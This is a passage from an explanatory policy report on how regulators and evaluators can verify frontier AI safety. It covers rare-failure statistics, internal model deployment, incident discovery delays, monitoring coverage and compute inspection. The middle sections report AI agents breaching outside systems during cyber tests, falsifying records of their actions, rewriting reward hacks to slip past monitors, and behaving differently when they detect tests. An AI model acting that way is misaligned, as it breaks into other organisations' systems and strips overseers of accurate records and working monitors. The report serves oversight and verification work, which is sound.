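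Some critics think benchmarks overstate what models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI, which suggest much shorter time horizons for real research. METR's November results partly support him, since models did worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding. But average performance on messy office work is a poor guide to the most a model can do under favourable conditions. In hacking, that maximum matters more for a safety regime than the average, because an attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked.

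### What a limited number of tests can rule out

Suppose testers have recorded 500 instances of dangerous behaviour and sorted them into types, and 25 of those types appear only once. The chance that the next instance is of a new type is then about 25 ÷ 500, or 5%, by the *Good-Turing* method, which an earlier section applied to a model's answers.

To see why, imagine removing one of the 500 findings at random. There is a 5% chance that it is one of the 25, in which case its type would be missing from the remaining 499. The next finding should be about as likely to be of a new type.

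*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) credits the method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing and calculates how large its error can be. With 500 findings, the typical error is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be 2% or 8%.

The estimate also depends on how testers define a type. If a stricter analyst split ten types with two findings each into 20 types with one each, the estimate would rise from 5% to 9%. Types that testers have seen only once or twice are also still poorly understood, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that have appeared in the data fewer than a set number of times.

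The 5% could represent one undiscovered type or hundreds of very rare ones. Estimating how many is much harder. If *n1* types have appeared once, *n2* twice and so on, the number of new types to expect in *t* times as many further findings is

*t × n1 − t² × n2 + t³ × n3 − t⁴ × n4 + …*

For another 2,000 findings, *t* is 4. If testers realised that one type had appeared four times, not three, the estimate would fall by 320 types (4³ + 4⁴). *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* uses a smoothed version of the estimate that gives less weight to the later terms.

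In that paper, including an estimate of unseen theorems reversed the ranking of two models. When asked repeatedly for the names of theorems, ChatGPT-3.5 produced 868 valid ones and the newer ChatGPT-4o produced 702. With the estimated unseen theorems included, the totals were 1,064 and 1,189. Across nine models, the answers contained between 19% and 84% of the estimated total. Naming theorems is much simpler than a dangerous skill, and the estimate extrapolates to 100 times as many answers as the models gave. But the result illustrates how a model can be capable of many correct answers that don't appear even in a long test.

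A separate calculation applies when a test finds no failures at all. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the *rule of three*:

*highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. At a million conversations a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need 3 million trials without a failure.

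This assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the limit after 1,000 apparently clean trials doubles to 0.6%. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT conversations. By the rule of three, establishing that for one kind of misbehaviour would take 100,000 clean conversations, or 200,000 if the audit missed half the cases.

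### When tests differ from real use

Both methods assume that testers draw their trials at random from the situations a model will encounter in use. If they don't, the calculations still produce an estimate, but it applies only to the test conditions and not to the model's actual use.

Suppose a model fails in 5% of tasks where it operates other software and never fails elsewhere. Such tasks make up 1% of the tests but 30% of real use. A set of 1,000 tests would contain ten of them, so the model would have a 60% chance of passing all 1,000. The rule of three would then put the failure rate at no more than 0.3%, but the rate in real use would be 1.5%. The Good-Turing estimate has the same problem. If all 500 findings came from conversations in English, its 5% is the chance that the next finding *in English* will be of a new type.

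A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. If it behaves better when it suspects one, even a million trials without misbehaviour would be weak evidence about how it behaves at other times. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about its oversight in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on each measure.

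Attackers don't choose their prompts at random. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may appear in only one in a million ordinary requests, but once someone publishes it, thousands of people can use it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Testers can learn more from a prompt by running it many times. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly look safe. But if users send 10,000 such prompts, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%.

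Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to predict what would happen with many more prompts than they had tested. They estimated the chance that each prompt would produce a given behaviour, then extrapolated from the trend among the ten most dangerous prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in 10^4 attempts and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 10^3. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under their method, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 49 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 for the worst prompt tested.

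In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Overestimating is safer for a developer deciding whether to release a model. But Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had started with, and real use can involve far more. They also drew both sets of prompts from the same source, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work if users began asking for different things.

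Other researchers make the rare event happen more often and then correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers more readily. The researchers sample from that version and weight each answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given prompt. Sampling the original model 500 times would usually produce no harmful answers.

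*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare behaviour in stages. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each of three stages keeps the top 10%, and 30% of the final prompts produce the behaviour, its estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. Unlike the method that alters the model, this one needs only the model's responses, so outsiders can use it on closed models. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 responses.

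Eshra and colleagues studied only excessively long and repetitive answers, and their results changed substantially depending on how they generated the random prompts. They warn against reading their probabilities as rates in real use. A regulator comparing two models would need the same caution and should at least test both on the same prompts.

Investigators also need examples of a rare behaviour to understand what triggers it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat the simple approach of sampling the model until it misbehaves and training a copy on the collected examples. This approach is least practical for the rarest behaviours, because it requires finding enough real examples first.

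In the most direct test of forecasts against real use, Williams and colleagues predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and compared them with ChatGPT traffic after its release. Across this and earlier releases, the predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst error was for calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found in 35.2, or 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

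The forecasts also covered only part of the model's use, because Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. Outside researchers can't access the conversations OpenAI studied, but they can run the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

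None of this would reliably reveal a very rare catastrophe. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the bias this introduces. They add that this would not be enough if a new model came with new tools, because past conversations may not contain the situations in which the model would misuse those tools.

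## Models in training and in internal use

Most of the duties and tests described so far apply when a developer releases a model or shortly before. By then, the developer's own staff may have used the model for months. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it publicly, and that Anthropic's staff used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still in training. He also cites a METR report from early 2026, which found that the best models inside companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

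How many models a release-based register misses depends on how often developers finish new models and how long they keep them inside:

*unreleased models in use ≈ new models per year × years of internal use before release*

The medians in Kumar and Manning's forecast imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If developers use each one internally for two months before release, about five such models are in use but unreleased at any time. With six months of internal use, the number is about 16. Models that developers never release would add to these figures.

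Developers use internal models to write code, run experiments, and train, evaluate and monitor other models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents doing this work may have fewer guardrails than public products. They may also have access to model weights (the files that make up a trained model), safety tests and training systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the models a company uses for research today affect what it releases later and how soon.

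### Who learns of a model at each stage

| Stage | Who outside the company learns of the model | Under what duty |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The European Commission, if the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP and is meant for the EU market | Notification within two weeks of knowing |
| Evaluation | Outside testers, including government institutes | Mostly voluntary agreements; the EU's Code of Practice calls for external evaluators |
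| Internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, through summaries of risk assessments | SB 53, normally every three months; EU duties are in dispute |
| Limited access | Selected customers; the US government, if the developer offers access | Contracts; Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) |
| Release | Everyone | California's transparency report; the EU's summary of training data |

The EU's notification is the earliest of these duties, and California has no equivalent. The Commission learns from the notification only that a large model is coming, not what the model can do.

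Outside testers usually evaluate only a snapshot of the model, which they query through an interface. According to Charnock and colleagues, most testers have had no access to the live systems in which developers train and use their models. Developers' participation has also been largely voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that had already submitted models to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

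The stages can overlap, as training and internal use did for Claude Opus 4.6. A model under evaluation can also affect outsiders before anyone has decided to use it, as several incidents in 2026 showed.

Under Executive Order 14409, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that public release typically follows the partner phase, so the government may see a model well over a month before the public does. An earlier proposal would have allowed 90 days.

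Even so, the government may get access to a model only late in its internal use. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before release and offers the full 30 days, the government has access for only the last sixth of that time. With two months of internal use, it has access for half. If the developer never plans to share the model, there is no release date from which to count back the 30 days.

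TechTarget questions whether the scheme will be voluntary in practice for companies that want government contracts. This pressure to take part would be weakest on a developer that sells nothing to the government.

### California's reports on internal use

SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage the risk of catastrophe from internal use of their own frontier models. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

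A quarterly reporting schedule can miss a short period of internal use. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before release, there is a one-in-three chance that no report falls due in that time. Six months of internal use would include two reporting dates.

The duty also covers risk assessments, not a list of models. A developer could send a careful summary about its most capable model without mentioning three others that its staff use, and the state could not easily notice the omission. A list of every internal model above the threshold, with the date staff began using each one, would give the state a register to check and reveal little about how the models work.

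*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a common format for the reports that California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice call for. It separates AI systems that misbehave on their own from insiders who misuse them, and covers means, motive and opportunity for each. An AI agent's opportunity would depend on what it can access and how much of its activity the company monitors, so a report in this format would need coverage figures like those discussed below.

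### Does the EU AI Act reach internal models?

The AI Act does not clearly say whether it covers a model that only its developer uses. The dispute arises from the distinction between a *model* and a *system*, which is a model combined with the software, tools and permissions it needs to act. The Act applies to a company that places a model or a system on the EU market. It also applies to a company that "puts into service" a system, which the Act defines to include supplying the system for the company's own use in the EU.

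A developer that gives its Paris office an internal coding agent has therefore arguably put a system into service. But the duties for frontier AI attach to models, and the Act never mentions putting a *model* into service. Pistillo fills this gap with Recital 97, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, under which a provider's model should count as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Most internal models would qualify, because a model can do little useful work without tools and permissions.

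Pistillo also notes that the Commission's guidelines list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo further argues that if the Act left out internal general-purpose models, it would cover a company's internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on its most capable ones.

The ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" supports the opposite view, since a company that keeps a product to itself hasn't obviously placed it on a market. Pistillo concedes that a broad reading would make the phrase mean almost the same as "putting into service". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 itself makes an exception for a provider that uses its own model in purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying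 a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, concludes that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a market launch. If so, it might not cover incidents in controlled test environments at all.

Two exemptions for research add to the disagreement. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo thinks this exemption ends when internal use begins, because the system then enters service. If internal use doesn't count as entering service, the exemption can last until public release.

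Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts or answers staff questions would not qualify. It is less clear whether a model built only to automate AI research would. Pistillo draws an analogy with EU chemicals law, which is more lenient towards small-scale experiments under controlled conditions than towards research aimed at products. On this reading, the exemption would cover a small model trained to study how deception arises, but not a system that makes the company's training runs more efficient.

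He accepts that the analogy has limits. Some pure science projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law defines research broadly. A purpose test is also hard to apply, because a general finding about how models learn may end up in the next product.

Pistillo's argument is strongest for models that do a company's everyday work. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot is plausibly essential to supplying it, so the exception in Recital 97 would not apply. His argument is weaker for models being tested, and several of the 2026 incidents began during testing. Both sides also rely on Recital 97, which can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The question will probably stay open until the Commission or a court rules on it.

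Even on the broad reading, the Act applies only if the company puts the system into service in the EU, has users there or uses the system's output there. If an American developer kept a model and everything it produced in California, the Act would not apply.

The dispute matters less for a model that its provider intends to sell in the EU, because the provider must notify the Commission early and must assess and reduce systemic risk during development as well as after release. If a company keeps a model for its own research, the dispute may determine whether the Commission learns of the model at all.

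### How long incidents stay hidden

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The breaches went back to April. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal on 18 June, but OpenAI learned of it only in August, and the Australian government only on 10 September.

The company did not notice the Australian case for 44 to 74 days. The government learned of it 10 to 40 days later, after 84 days in total. In Anthropic's case, the disclosure came 91 to 120 days after the earliest breach.

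A third case came to light much faster. OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face (2026) dates it to 11–13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, within nine days of the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Such delays mean that some incidents have always happened but not yet come to light. If incidents occur at a steady rate and the developer eventually finds them all,

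*incidents not yet found ≈ incidents per month × average delay in months*

Suppose a company's agents cause two incidents a month and the company takes two months on average to find each one. At any time, about four incidents are undiscovered. If the company misses one incident in five entirely, about five more each year will never be found.

Delays in discovering incidents also make the recent past look safer than it was. Suppose the average delay is 60 days and an undiscovered incident has the same chance of being found each day. The company would find 39% of incidents within 30 days, 78% within 90 days and 95% within 180 days. A report written at the end of a quarter would include only about 48% of that quarter's incidents, because the company would have had little time to find those from the final weeks. If the report listed three incidents, the best estimate of the quarter's total would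 be about six. Epidemiologists adjust recent case counts for reporting delays in a similar way.

Three incidents are too few to establish an average delay, and they probably make it look too short. An incident from April 2026 that takes a year to find cannot appear in any record from October 2026. All three also had an outside victim who might have noticed something. If an agent quietly damaged its own company's safety research, no outsider would be able to report it.

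A developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about, so a reporting deadline such as California's 15 days can shorten only the time between discovery and disclosure. Discovering incidents sooner requires better monitoring inside the company.

### How much agent activity companies monitor

Developers use separate AI models, called monitors, to read records of what their internal agents have done. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how the monitors flag suspicious activity for human reviewers to examine. Charnock and colleagues propose that independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's check each part of this process.

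A basic measure is the share of *consequential* agent activity that monitors cover. Charnock and colleagues count activity as consequential if it involves sensitive data, production systems, model weights or training infrastructure. They also include evaluation runs and subagent calls, in which one agent gives part of its task to another.

Charnock and colleagues report that developers don't disclose this share for all their internal agents. The nearest published figure is from a post about internal coding agents, in which OpenAI reports that monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic. That is probably a percentage of those agents' traffic, not of everything OpenAI's models do inside the company. The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

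A coverage figure can depend heavily on which activity is counted and how it is weighted. Suppose a company monitors 99.9% of its million coding sessions and none of its 20,000 evaluation runs. Its coverage is 99.9% if only coding sessions are counted and 97.9% if evaluation runs are included. If assessors judge that the evaluation runs carry half the risk, coverage weighted by risk is about 50%.

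OpenAI says it expanded its monitoring after the attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, its monitoring requirements now also cover training and evaluation in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

Anthropic's monitoring had gaps as well. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of it from inside the company. The monitoring did not cover agents that ran outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it missed all subagent calls. Anthropic fixed the subagent problem within a day of hearing about it.

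### Test activity

A company's own coverage figure can leave out activity that its systems never record. Evaluators can check for such gaps by running test activity through the live monitoring system and seeing whether it appears. If all 300 of 300 test runs appear, then by the rule of three, the system misses at most about 1% of such activity, with 95% confidence.

That limit applies only to the kinds of activity in the test. If all 300 runs used the main coding tool, the result would not apply to subagents or training runs. Evaluators should test each route separately and check whether an agent could make its own activity escape the monitors. METR found a flaw of this kind at Anthropic, which could cause the system to misclassify agent traffic, making that traffic less likely to be monitored. METR thought the flaw would have been hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

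Records can be incomplete or false even where monitoring exists. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used methods that falsified the record of their actions. A monitor that reads only transcripts would not see the missing activity and could be misled by the falsified records.

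Test activity can also measure how often monitors detect bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that its training monitors reliably detected around 90% of known *reward hacks*, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. This figure may not hold for hacks that Anthropic did not already know about.

Anthropic also had a model rewrite the hacks that its monitor had caught, letting it see the monitor's reasoning between attempts. About 40% of the tested hacks then fell below the monitor's severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard, but METR's researcher found that simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors on Anthropic's internal agents.

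### The share of flags that people review

A flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. The simplest measure is the share of flagged cases that people review, but the result depends on whether the company counts cases that an automatic filter discards before review. Suppose monitors flag 1,000 cases, the filter discards 600, and people read 300 of the remaining 400. The company could report that people review 75% of the cases sent to them, although they review only 30% of all flagged cases.

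Charnock and colleagues cite no published figure for either share. They report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated how its system summarises flagged cases or how people review them. Anthropic sometimes changes its filters without measuring how many real cases the new version misses. In training, people review only part of what the automated checks flag.

Speed needs its own measure, because monitors often read transcripts after the agent has acted. A company could publish the share of flags that people review within an hour, a day and a week. For training runs, Charnock and colleagues suggest checking whether flags reach people soon enough to affect the run.

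These measures combine in the same way as the steps in end-to-end coverage:

*share of harmful actions that reach a person = share recorded × share of those monitored × share of those flagged × share of those reviewed*

With invented values of 90%, 95%, 80% and 30%, only 21% of harmful actions would reach a person. The 30% is the share of all flags that pass the filter. If the filter is good at keeping serious cases, the share for harmful actions should be higher, and using 30% would make the system look worse than it is.

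Evaluators can avoid this problem by tracking test cases through to review. They could insert 100 staged examples of harmful behaviour, spread across coding, evaluation and training, then count how many reach a reviewer and how long each takes. If 40 reach a reviewer, the measured share is 40%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Companies change their agents and monitors continuously, so evaluators would have to repeat the test regularly to keep the figure useful.

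## Checking a claim of full coverage

When a developer reports that people review 30% of its flagged cases, an evaluator can check the figure against the company's records. A claim that a register lists every model, or that a country has declared every data centre, is harder to check. An inspector who visits each declared site and compares it with its entry can test whether the entries are correct, but learns little about whether any sites are missing. No single inspection can prove full coverage, although one that finds an undeclared data centre disproves it.

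Regulators can still collect evidence that an omission is unlikely. The value of finding no violation depends on where they looked and how likely they were to find one if it existed.

### Three claims to check

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues break the problem into claims about computing hardware. If all the claims are true, no large violation is possible.

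| Claim | What inspectors start with | How they can check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate and follow the rules | The declaration, the chips and the model | Repeat part of the declared training; test the model | A false record that passes the check |
| Known data centres have no undeclared uses | The number of chips and how long they ran | Compare the declared work with what the chips could have done | Work that fits within the margin of error |
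| There are no hidden data centres | No list | Track chips from the factory; use intelligence and informants | A site that none of these methods reaches |

Baker and colleagues split the first claim in two, because a developer can declare something accurately and still break the rules. For example, it might declare a model that lacks a required approval and hope nobody notices. Their framework covers only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for months.

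For the second claim, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes *compute accounting*. A data centre records what its chips did, inspectors verify the record, and the owner shows that too little chip time is unaccounted for to complete a prohibited training run. The records must be nearly complete. Over 90 days, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 9 million chip-days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, takes about 11,700 chip-days under that draft's assumptions. To rule out one such run, the owner would have to account for 99.87% of the available time. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, 98.7% would be enough.

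Full coverage requires all three claims to be true. Suppose inspectors are 95% confident in each of the first two and 85% confident that there are no hidden sites. If the three judgements are independent, the inspectors' confidence in full coverage should be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85, or about 77%. A violator could also split a run between a hidden site and unexplained time at a declared one, keeping each part too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each route at half the overall limit to allow for this.

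### How many items to inspect

Inspectors don't have to examine every declared item. The calculation behind the rule of three, which an earlier section applied to tests of a model, also works for random inspections. If a share *f* of the items breaks the rules, the chance that *n* checks find at least one violation is

*1 − (1 − f)^n*

If 1% of items break the rules, inspectors who check 300 items have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. For the same chance, they need 29 checks if the share is 10% and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

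When a list is much longer than the sample, the number of checks needed depends on the share of items that break the rules and hardly at all on the list's length. A fixed number of violations therefore becomes harder to find as the total grows. For example, 1,000 chips that break the rules are 1% of 100,000 chips but only 0.01% of 10 million. At 0.01%, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding any of them.

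As in tests of a model, the formula assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one violation in 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. The formula also assumes that the owner can't predict which items the inspectors will choose, or swap those items beforehand.

The checks must be random across the whole list, too. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips break the rules, all in one of 100 equally large buildings. A random sample of 300 chips from the full list has a 95% chance of including at least one that breaks the rules. Inspectors could save travel by choosing three buildings at random and examining all 100 chips in each, but the same number of checks would then have only a 3% chance of finding one.

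Even with a perfect sample, inspectors learn nothing about items missing from the list. If every declared chip complies and the violation is on undeclared chips, they will not find it, however many declared chips they examine.

### Sampling AI chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies sampling to AI training. In its design, software built into each chip occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner keeps records of every training run and must show which run produced each fingerprint. Inspectors read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and check those chips for tampering. They can detect a prohibited run from a single chip that was used in it.

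A chip used in the run might not have stored a fingerprint during the period inspectors check, so the share of violating chips has to be multiplied by the probability that such a chip stored one. In Shavit's example, each chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average and inspectors check 30-day periods, which makes that probability 95%.

Shavit considered a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A training run of about 10^25 FLOP spread over a year would need about 105 of them, or one in 95,000. Detecting it with 90% probability within 30 days of its end would take roughly 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

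The workload is proportional to the world's computing capacity and inversely proportional to the size of the run. Shavit's 10 million chips equal 30 million H100s. At the growth rate discussed earlier, the world would have 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and inspectors would need about 390,000 checks. Lowering the limit to 10^24 FLOP would multiply the number of checks by ten in either case.

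These figures assume that inspectors know about every chip, that every chip has the logging software, and that tampering leaves visible damage. They also cover only runs at least twice the legal limit, because a fingerprint taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that governments may be unable to find some of them. Data centres also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling. He found no simple way to tell the two kinds of work apart, so some chips would have to be exempt until there is one.

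Shavit's inspections depend on a complete register of chips, which he would build by tracking them from the factory. Scher and Thiergart also consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres, since chips come through a narrow supply chain and developers may learn to spread one training run across many sites. They warn that most of the verification methods they studied need years of research before they can be used. Until then, they argue, inspectors could often make up for the missing technology by visiting data centres and counting the chips.

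### What a clean search proves

If officials think there is a 20% chance that a country has an undeclared facility, and a search that detects 80% of such facilities finds nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 5%. Among 100 such countries, 20 would have a facility, and the search would detect 16 of these and miss four. It would find nothing in 84 countries, and four of those, or about 5%, would have a facility.

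A search that finds only 30% of facilities would expose six and miss 14. It would come up clean in 94 countries, and 14 of those, about 15%, would have a facility. Both searches found nothing, but the first lowered the chance from 20% to 5% and the second only to 15%. In general,

*chance after a clean search = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)*

where *p* is the chance before the search and *d* is the detection probability. To lower a 20% chance to 1%, a search would have to find 96% of facilities.

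The result also depends on how likely a hidden facility seemed before the search. Suppose a rival government put the chance at 50%. If a search that would detect such a facility 80% of the time found nothing, the government would still put the chance at 17%. Governments that start with different estimates can therefore accept the same evidence and disagree about whether it is good enough.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a site has been missed. If three independent searches, each with a 30% chance of finding such a site, all find nothing, that chance falls to about 8%. It falls only to about 15% if all three searches tend to miss the same sites.

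A search that finds nothing can make one kind of facility very unlikely while leaving another almost as likely as before. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a large hidden site and a 10% chance of a small one, but not both. Satellites are much better at finding large sites, so suppose a search has a 95% chance of detecting a large site and a 10% chance of detecting a small one. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a large site falls to 0.6%, but the chance of a small one stays at about 10%. An announcement that inspectors found no undeclared facilities would therefore be far more useful if it included the detection probability for each size.

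### The AI Office's first requests

The EU has begun to check what developers tell it. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Published accounts disagree about when it sent them and to whom.

The AI Office most likely sent its first requests for information on Monday 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Two reports from 26 August support it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* put the requests in that week, and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) described them as already sent. Mondaq gives the date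 as Saturday 29 August. According to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, posted about the Commission's action on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date.

Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received requests about copyright, separate from those about safety. But a Commission spokesman quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* gave more than 30 as the total for both subjects. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies received requests about safety and about 20 received requests about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures roughly add up to the spokesman's total, so the copyright group was probably closer to 20 companies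 than 30.

The Commission at first declined to name any recipients. Virkkunen has since confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

In its safety requests, the Commission asked companies how they protect their models from theft, by people or by AI, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations. TVN24 reports that the Commission sent the requests with guidance on how to conduct external evaluations.

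Companies must answer the AI Office's requests, but Euractiv reports that they can be fined for not responding only if they ignore a second request. They can also be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of a model, require changes or restrict the model's availability in the EU.

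The requests mainly test correctness, because they went to companies the AI Office already knew. They didn't go to all of those companies either. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the European Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. The Commission describes such technical discussions as its first choice for assessing compliance.

The recipients also aren't a random sample, so if three of the ten safety answers proved false, that wouldn't mean 30% of all developers give false answers. There are so few frontier companies that the AI Office could examine all of them in depth.

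Access to the companies would help in looking for undeclared models. Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and interview people, but these apply to AI systems that a company builds on its own model. Mondaq mentions no equivalent power for the models themselves.

### Reports from insiders

Someone who works on an undeclared model can reveal it even if no public document mentions it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. These companies can report problems with the models they use, but usually only a developer's staff would know about a model the developer keeps internal.

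If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87% with 100 such people but only 18% with ten. A year without a report would therefore lower a 20% suspicion of a violation to about 3% if 100 people would know about it, and to 17% if ten would.

It is generous to assume that staff decide independently whether to report a hidden project, because a government would choose loyal people and threaten them all with the same punishment. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They still count both among the checks that governments could introduce soonest, since neither needs new technology.

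If a reporting channel receives no reports, companies may be complying, or staff may not know about the channel or trust it. A steady flow of minor reports would be some evidence that the channel works, much as detecting cases of non-polio paralysis shows that polio surveillance works.

### Audits in Illinois and choices in California

California relies largely on developers to describe their own checks. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) reports that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework covering how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. This appears to leave the developer considerable freedom over what those third parties examine.

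Illinois has adopted a similar approach, and its audits begin in 2028. An auditor can compare a developer's promises with its records. To check completeness, though, the auditor would have to start from the developer's chips and ask for every model trained on them, because an audit that starts from the developer's own list of models would test only that list.

California still has to decide much of how its law will work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies several choices: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The title comes from the approach recommended in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and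 government bodies verify it.

A framework must be specific enough for someone to verify it. A promise to test models "regularly" is almost impossible to break, but if a developer promises to test every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP before staff use it, an auditor can check that against training records and the dates on which staff gained access.

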